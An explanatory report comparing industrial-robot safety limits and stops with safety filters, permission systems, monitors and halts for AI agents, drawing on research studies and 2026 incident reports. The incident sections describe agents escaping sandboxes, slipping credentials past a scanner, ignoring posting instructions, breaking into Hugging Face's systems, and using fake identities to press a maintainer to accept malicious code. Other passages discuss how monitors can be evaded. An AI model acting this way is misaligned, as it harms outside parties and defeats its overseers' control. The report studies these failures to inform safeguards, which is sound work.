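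The dynamics of an arm follow from physics, so a filter can predict how the arm will brake even if it cannot predict the learned model's next command. The effects of a software agent's commands are fairly predictable in a closed copy of the system, but less so in a live one where other people and programs are changing the same data. For a chat adviser, the filter would have to predict how a person will respond. Bajcsy and Fisac propose assuming a range of plausible responses and guarding against the worst of them. If the range includes everything anyone might do with a recipe, the adviser can hardly recommend any cooking, which is the freezing robot problem again. A range that is too narrow would miss dangerous responses, such as that of the child with the metal bowl.

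An independent monitor for a robot can be a separate safety controller with no learned parts, although it is less independent if it relies on a learned vision system to locate people. Ordinary code outside the agent can enforce the agent's permissions and payment caps. Judging whether an email is misleading requires understanding language, which in practice means using another AI model, and a chat adviser needs this kind of check on every answer. Bajcsy and Fisac give examples, which they call anecdotal, of OpenAI's GPT-4 recognising that a metal bowl in a microwave is dangerous and that a conversation about popcorn might have led to harm. A monitor trained on much the same text as the adviser may also share its blind spots.

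For most fixed arms, standing still is an acceptable fallback state, as long as nobody is trapped. A walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall over, so it needs a fallback policy that keeps it balanced. An agent can usually pause before it sends or deletes something, but pausing afterwards does not help. A chat adviser can refuse to answer at any time. Refusing is harmless when somebody wants a film recommendation, but it may be very harmful when somebody describes thoughts of suicide or asks what to do for a choking child.

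The last condition is the least certain for all three. A conventional robot program has no tendency to evade its speed limit, but a learned model might acquire one without any intention. This could happen if training for faster packing favoured approaches from behind a stack of cartons, where the scanner detects people later. A software agent has more ways round a limit, because it can write programs, request access and ask people for help. Bajcsy and Fisac note that chatbots already produce flattering answers because training rewards them for pleasing users. An adviser trained against a monitor could similarly learn wording that gets past it.

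Robot limits on contact with people therefore carry over well to an arm that uses a learned model. For software agents, similar limits can be set on access, amounts and rates, but somebody has to choose the thresholds without much evidence. Numerical limits could apply to little of what a chat adviser does.

### Harm that adds up, and harm that happens in one step

Even a well-measured limit can fail to prevent harm that accumulates. The force limits for robots treat each contact separately, which is reasonable as long as people recover from one bump before the next. But copied records accumulate. An agent capped at 100 customer records an hour can copy 2,400 in a day, and a database of 50,000 in three weeks, without exceeding its cap. Ten such agents could copy the whole database in a little over two days.

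A limit on the total solves part of this problem and fits the mathematics of the filter. Suppose an agent may copy at most 500 records for a task, so the margin is 500 minus the number already copied. If the filter lets the agent use a fifth of the remaining margin each hour, it can copy 100 records in the first hour, 80 in the second and 64 in the third, and the total never exceeds 500. Agents that share the work would have to share the limit too. A legitimate job such as a full backup would exceed the limit, so somebody would have to raise it and remember to lower it again.

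Irreversible actions are harder to limit, because a rate cap allows at least one. An agent capped at 100 deletions an hour can destroy the only copy of a file with its first. A robot 1.5 metres away must pass through every shorter distance before it makes contact, which gives the filter time to slow it down. But a single command can take a company from three backups to none, so the margin goes from comfortable to negative in one step, with no gradual approach for a filter to slow.

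A filter could still catch such a command by first simulating its result and checking whether a fallback state would remain reachable. No fallback state is reachable once the last copy is gone. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that correcting an agent's goals is futile if the agent has already made the right goals impossible to achieve. The only safe response is to hold the command until a person approves it, so for actions of this kind the limit amounts to a halt.

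Designers can sometimes make the action reversible instead. If deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, a supervisor has a month to notice a mistaken deletion and restore them, much as a protective separation distance gives a robot arm room to brake. A company can arrange this for its own files, but it cannot undo an email that an outside recipient has read.

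## Tests and usage studies of limits and interruptions in AI systems

Bajcsy and Fisac proposed safety filters for chatbots and AI agents in 2024 and have since built one for language models with four colleagues. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) compares this filter, which corrects an AI system's actions, with a monitor that only blocks them.

### Steering away or switching off

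The main test is a driving simulation. A language model reads a text description of a car's position, two obstacles and the edges of a track. Every half second, the model chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car always moves at 10 metres per second, so it covers 5 metres between choices. A run succeeds if the car reaches the end of the track, and fails if it hits an obstacle or leaves the track.

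The researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama model to judge whether a steering choice would still leave a way to avoid a crash, and to pick a safer choice if not. This filter, called ReGuard, learned from the outcomes of simulated drives, whereas most existing filters for language models learn from texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In the first comparison, ReGuard and several other systems each steered the car for the whole run.

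| System steering the car | Reached the end | Crashed or left the track |
|---|---|---|
| Small network given the exact positions as numbers | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama model trained on another model's verdicts about each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on consequences clearly helped. The table is weaker evidence of what general models can do, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no practice at the task, GPT-5 ran on its lowest reasoning setting, and newer models have since replaced both.

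Most of ReGuard's mistakes were failures to detect dangerous choices. It detected only 56 per cent of the choices that led to a crash, because it overestimated its ability to recover. An integrator who overestimates how well a robot can brake makes the same kind of error.

In the second comparison, three Llama models of different sizes drove, and a filter intervened only when it predicted a failure. The filter was either ReGuard or a retrained version of Llama Guard, a widely used monitor. This version ended the run if it predicted that the next action would cause a crash. ReGuard achieved the highest success rate with all three models. The retrained Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but the cars reached the end no more often than they did without it.

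The halting monitor's results depended largely on the design of the test, because a run that ended early could neither reach the end of the track nor crash. Pandya and colleagues say this lets the monitor "cheat", since a real vehicle cannot stop instantly, but they also gave the car no brakes. A car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs about 7 metres to stop from the test speed. The halting monitor looked only one step ahead, which gives at most 5 metres of warning, so even a car with brakes would have hit the obstacle at about 5.5 metres per second. Two steps of warning would have been enough. The experiment therefore shows that steering away gets more cars to the end of the track than switching off the simulation does, but it doesn't compare steering with braking in time.

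The researchers also paired the halting monitor with a model that could steer. When this model steered throughout, it reached the end in 81.9 per cent of runs. As a backup for the monitor, it hardly improved the success rate, because the monitor handed over control when a crash was already unavoidable. The formula for speed and separation monitoring (SSM) includes the system's reaction time because a response that comes too late can't prevent a collision.

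### A shopping cart and a simulated driver

In a second task, an AI system had to bring a shopping cart under a budget of 50 dollars by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard managed this for seven of eight carts, and Llama models without the special training managed four or five. With so few carts, the difference is weak evidence. GPT-4o also managed seven without any extra training, so a purpose-built filter may be unnecessary for familiar tasks. The task did not include a condition in which the system simply halted. Halting would probably have done well, because a customer whose over-budget cart was refused at checkout would lose little more than time.

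In the third task, ReGuard gave advice to a driver, played by another language model, whenever the driver's intended move looked dangerous. The share of successful runs rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a second driver, which listened only to advice that sounded urgent, it rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. ReGuard intervened at 62 per cent of the steps with the first driver and 72 per cent with the second, which left neither much independence. ReGuard's instructions also included the correct move, so the task tested how well it could persuade a language model, which may not respond as a person would.

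Pandya and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. Their method needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions cause harm, and they acknowledge that many agent tasks lack one. Like any safety filter, theirs covers only the harms its designers specified. A filter trained to keep a shopping cart under budget would not stop the agent from removing a customer's medicine to meet that budget.

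### Safety filters on robots that learn

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work that added safety filters to such models, including a layer that checks each movement for collisions while the robot runs.

These models often plan several movements at once, so a filter that checks one movement at a time suits them poorly. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) introduces a filter that checks the whole series. In a trial on a real robot, the filter steered the arm around a bottle, and the robot completed its task. A protective stop would also have saved the bottle but left the task unfinished. The trial demonstrates what a filter can do but does not measure how often one would fail.

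*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a less successful filter that kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also kept it from lifting the bag. The researchers argue that a filter trained on yes-or-no labels, such as "spilled" and "not spilled", cannot distinguish safer actions from riskier ones until the last moment. They want the safety margin to shrink gradually as danger grows, just as the distance between a robot arm and a person shrinks as they get closer to a collision.

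Corrections can also make a learned model's later movements worse. According to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a filter may push a robot away from the behaviour covered by its training demonstrations. If all the demonstrations approached a cup from the left, and the filter sends the arm round to the right, the model's next movement may be a poor one. The paper proposes training the model on more varied demonstrations. So a filter that works well with a conventional robot program may require changes to the model when a learned model is in control.

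### ISO categories applied to AI-controlled robots

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, based a safety test for such robots on ISO/TS 15066. They sort violations into three categories:

- Critical. A robot brings a dangerous tool, such as a knife, too close to a person.
- Dangerous. The arm or the object it carries moves too fast near a person, or the gripper lets go too early, for example while handing over hot tea.
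- Risky. The robot hits something that it should not touch, with no person in its immediate work area.

The test has three simulated tasks in each category, such as cutting an apple or pouring wine. Two AI models controlled the arm, with 20 runs per task. Under deliberate attack, the arm broke the rules in more than half of the runs on average. The paper's introduction gives rates of 52 per cent for critical violations, 67 for dangerous ones and 50 for risky ones, but the individual task results average 72, 52 and 50 per cent. The overall rate is similar either way, but it is unclear which kind of violation is easiest to cause.

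These rates do not measure how often a robot would break the rules when nobody is attacking it. Huang and colleagues also tested no safeguards, so their results cannot show whether a limit or a stop would have worked better. The results do support giving such a robot an independent monitor, although one that checks only speed would not detect a slow-moving gripper dropping the tea.

The categories also follow the ISO methods only loosely. Huang and colleagues derive the critical category from the monitored stop, in which the robot stays still, but their robot keeps moving and they measure its distance from the person. The dangerous category comes from speed and separation monitoring (SSM), but it uses a fixed speed threshold and omits the protective separation distance. None of the categories measures contact force, so a robot could pass the test and still press too hard on a person's hand.

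### How people supervise coding agents

All these tests ran without a human supervisor. The largest source of evidence about supervisors is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which the company studied its own product, Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code stops briefly to ask the user to approve most changes and commands. Users can also switch to automatic approval and interrupt the agent while it works.

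| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so people usually don't leave the agent alone for long. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

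Anthropic's conclusion that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for moments when they need to intervene is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. A user who approves each step can reject a bad one without interrupting the agent, so interruptions become more necessary when approval is automatic. Users who trusted the agent from the start may also be more likely to stay for 750 sessions.

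Few of these interruptions resemble an emergency stop. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but preventing harm is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Industrial robots have no real equivalent, because the model triggers this stop itself, without a person or a separate safety system. The stop depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

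Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's staff could not check the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons.

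### Approval fatigue

Approving each step protects people only if they read and understand the requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated. It also points out that an agent's actions may have effects that do not appear in the code it produces, so checking the finished code cannot replace checking the actions.

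*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request lacked the information the user needed to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any command.

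These counts do not show that automatic approval makes trouble more likely. The 80 reports are 28 per cent of the total, which is within the range Anthropic found for sessions with full automatic approval, roughly 20 to 40 per cent depending on users' experience. The two figures cover different products and users, so the comparison is only approximate.

Developers describe a more selective approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Participants were generally comfortable granting narrow, low-risk access but much more reluctant about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. How closely they checked also depended on trust and time pressure. Salerno and colleagues advise software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because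 the approvals may only reflect fatigue. The interviewees came partly from the researchers' professional network. The study also relies on participants' accounts of their own habits, so it cannot show how many harmful requests they approved.

### Permissions set in advance

One way to reduce fatigue is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which Claude Code can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. Claude Code works without asking inside these limits. If it tries to go outside them, the system blocks the attempt and asks the user, much like a protective stop.

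In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84 per cent. Anthropic describes this reduction as safe but gives no sample size or method. It also does not report whether users read the remaining requests more carefully or whether the agent caused less damage.

Like the access limits in Singapore's framework, the sandbox works as a fence. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read and alter the project it is working on. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company has since revised its designs after failures, some of which involved routes out of the sandbox that it had deliberately left open.

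Anthropic's engineers designed those boundaries, but ordinary users may have to set their own. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well 113 people with no professional software background did this. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group approved or rejected every action, and a second group had an AI model review the actions. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

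The third group had the weakest protection. Its 35 members blocked about 40 per cent of unrequested actions, letting through 148 of 245. People who judged every action blocked 20 percentage points more (uncertainty range about 8 to 32), and the AI reviewer blocked 14.5 points more (about 3 to 26).

This is weak evidence against firm limits, because the participants set so few of them. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, they approved 133 themselves when the system asked, and only 15 went through automatically under an "allow" rule. It is less clear why these participants approved more unrequested actions than those who judged every action. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the worst actions, but Yan compared the three designs as a whole, so the study cannot isolate a cause.

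The rules reduced requests from 18 to an average of 10.9 per person. However, five of the 18 actions fell outside all four categories and ran automatically, which accounts for most of the reduction. The third group did not reliably save time when the time spent setting the rules is included. Eighteen scripted actions are also too few to produce the fatigue of a working day with hundreds of requests, which is where preset rules should help most.

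Yan had also assigned every action to the right category for the participants beforehand, an advantage real users would lack. In a separate test, an AI model sorted 100 unfamiliar software tools by what they do, using only their descriptions. It matched people's labels for the main action for 90 per cent of the tools, but got the complete set of action labels right for only 69 per cent. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools, so everyday ones may be easier. Still, if the model fails to label a tool as able to delete files, a "never delete" rule will not block that tool.

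## AI agents limited and stopped in 2026: the incident reports

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported cases of AI agents getting past their limits or acting where nobody had set any. Most of these agents were in tests, training or internal use, often without the safeguards that customers' versions have. But they acted on real computer systems, and people had to stop them.

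### A long-running model that OpenAI paused and then monitored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the closest a company has come so far to replacing a halt with monitored operation. The case involved a model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI allowed limited internal use in a sandbox that blocked access to outside systems, and a scanner checked for login credentials.

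These limits failed in at least two cases. In the first, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat system, but the model instead followed the rules of the public contest it was working on, which called for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After about an hour it found a way out of the sandbox and posted publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

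In the second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task. The scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model then got its credential past the scanner. It stated openly that it was doing this, both to the user and in its reasoning.

The sandbox had seemed adequate partly because earlier models gave up when they met such restrictions, and none had spent an hour trying to get around them. Similarly, an integrator who tests a robot's brakes only with an empty gripper does not learn how the robot will stop with a full load.

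OpenAI found these problems through its own monitoring and paused internal use. It gives no dates for the pause, but wrote on 20 July that the restart had begun several weeks earlier. During the pause, it built new tests from the failures and gave users a better view of long sessions. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, which its models had been bad at.

The most important addition was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, whereas many existing controls check one action at a time. For example, an agent may have permission to read a customer list, compress files and email a supplier. Each action is acceptable on its own, but by combining them the agent can send the customer list to the supplier. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue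 if the alarm was false.

This monitor triggers the equivalent of a robot's protective stop. Unlike a safety filter, it doesn't slow the model or choose a safer action. OpenAI therefore replaced one long halt of all internal use with potentially many short halts, each affecting a single session. The arrangement is closest to speed and separation monitoring (SSM).

However, a laser scanner measures a distance, while OpenAI's monitor has to judge what a series of actions is leading to. OpenAI has not published a threshold for that judgement or a false alarm rate. It says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. Users who see many false alarms may start approving every restart, as happens with permission requests.

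Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It gives no counts, and the model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay.

Some of the misses are less reassuring than their rating suggests. In one, the model issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on a machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out, though any damage would have been limited to that machine. In another, the model entered its user's other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter colleagues' machines.

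OpenAI reports no serious circumvention since the restart. That is encouraging, but the record covers only several weeks of limited internal use. OpenAI published this account the same day it found evidence linking its agents to an attack on another company.

### Hugging Face: a halt after the harm

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were being tested on their ability to exploit software flaws. They ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, though they could use an internal store of software packages. The agents still found ways to communicate with each other and to reach the internet.

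Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The dates in the next table come from OpenAI's own report.

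| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from the test | On-call staff investigated and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the package store | OpenAI took the store offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
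| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the test and blocked it from running again |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI traced remaining copies of the models involved | It shut down the main model's family, including one last version on 29 July |

Hugging Face noticed the harm first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack, without knowing who was responsible, five days before OpenAI named its own models as the source. The attack had also begun to wind down by itself because many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

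OpenAI stopped the test about a day after the alert of 19 July. This was twelve days after the agents had reached the internet and a week after the break-in ended. In terms of speed and separation monitoring (SSM), nearly all of this delay was reaction time, because it came before anyone gave the command to stop.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission as early as 26 May. A stop on 27 June might have prevented the attack, although the agents later used a different flaw. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

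The halt was also slow to complete. A robot's emergency stop acts on one machine within reach of the button, whereas OpenAI had to find agents, accounts and copies of models across a large computing system. The company is now developing tools to halt tests by type of work, agent or task, so that staff can stop them "quickly and conclusively".

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and stopped all its training and use. The affected models can return only after a separate decision for each workload, with restricted network access and monitoring. OpenAI did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber tests to resume.

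### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber security challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. The agents did not escape the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It had also not told the agents to leave real people and organisations alone. The results therefore do not measure how well normal safeguards work.

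AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. One sustained effort by a single agent accounted for most of the behaviour.

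In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused, to accept the change. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the agents may have been active for up to three days before the team noticed. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take about 26,000 actions in three days and 360 in an hour, so halving the time to notice would prevent far more actions than halving the time to stop.

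The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the tests as they ran. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope as they happen. It will also require staff to justify internet access for each test, and will check that the agents can solve each task in the intended way. AISI gives no date for restarting the tests.

### Pauses in training and testing

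OpenAI and Anthropic also halted work that had not gone wrong. These pauses resemble closing a robot cell to reassess its safety after an accident. The companies set the terms of the pauses themselves, and the AI Act's requirement for a stop button does not apply yet.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | Terms of restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Some training of its most advanced models | Two weeks; until 28 August for one large run | New security and monitoring requirements |
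| Anthropic, after three incidents of its own | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | New monitoring; manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs after tests of its defences; no internet access |

OpenAI's first pause came closest to a slowdown rather than a stop. The company first suspended the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. According to OpenAI's later account, smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, while the company held back larger ones that used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.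 A company can reduce the size of a training run, as it can a robot's speed, but OpenAI does not say how much safer a smaller run is.

The halts were expensive. Fortune (2026) reports expert estimates that OpenAI used 4 to 15 million dollars' worth of computing power to investigate the attack, and OpenAI says the new controls also delayed its research. In early August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its next flagship model, because of the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

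Anthropic nevertheless paused some work that summer. It runs most of its cyber tests without an internet connection and tells the model it has none, but in the three incidents its agents took unauthorised actions on live systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that both kinds of test have resumed with additional controls.

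Anthropic resumed training in stages. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, says that most reinforcement learning is running again with a new classifier. The company designed the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it, the danger theorists see in training a system against its own monitor. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand, and others until a better version of the classifier was ready.

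The cause of OpenAI's September training pause is less clear. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributed the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The second explanation fits the dates better. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, several days before the disclosure.

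OpenAI had said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before the restart. It also says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

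The training restarted with tighter restrictions and a better stopping mechanism. The bar on internet access is a fixed boundary, and none of the published terms includes a limit that tightens as danger grows, as the speed limit does under SSM. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expects to have to pause again.

### Who wrote the accounts

Most of this evidence comes from organisations describing their own failures. They have the best records, but they choose what to count and publish. Sessions in which a limit held rarely lead to a report, so the incidents cannot show how often limits fail.

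The Hugging Face attack had the most independent scrutiny. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's premises and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly 400,000 dollars. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their review did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, adds that they did not assess how effective the safeguards were.

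According to OpenAI, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. The investigators, whose review was limited, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. If the investigators are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

A later review by METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

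### Missing halts or badly built limits

In each of these cases people ended up halting something, which supports the view that limits need to be backed by the ability to halt. Nobody at AISI had listed "posing as several people to win over a maintainer" among the actions to block, but staff could end the runs without having foreseen it. The weak point of this argument is that a halt that depends on somebody's judgement can fail even when the alarm works. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had already linked the activity to the test and could have stopped it, but decided not to.

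The other reading is that the limits were badly built and can be improved. Many of the failures had ordinary causes. OpenAI gave many agents the same login for the package store, AISI left the internet open, and the September incident began with a configuration error. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses for customers. After the attack, it ran preliminary experiments with the customer version's instructions and surrounding software, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. In each recorded run that OpenAI checked, a second model that reviews risky actions before they are carried out would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

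Those results favour better limits, but less strongly than they seem to, because the reviewing model judged recordings, in which the agents could not react to a blocked action. The long-running model had reacted to a block by finding a way around it.

The tasks also contributed. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. AISI had misconfigured some of its runs, so the agents wrongly believed they could not succeed within the rules. This fits the theoretical point that a limit that blocks an agent's work gives the agent a reason to get around it. Removing impossible tasks should therefore help, though some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

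Better-built limits may also stop being good enough. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance. At OpenAI, agents found new ways out even after the summer's security work.

The two readings are compatible, since better limits would make halts rarer but not unnecessary. The incidents support keeping both limits and halts more than they support relying on repaired limits alone. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through another weakness.
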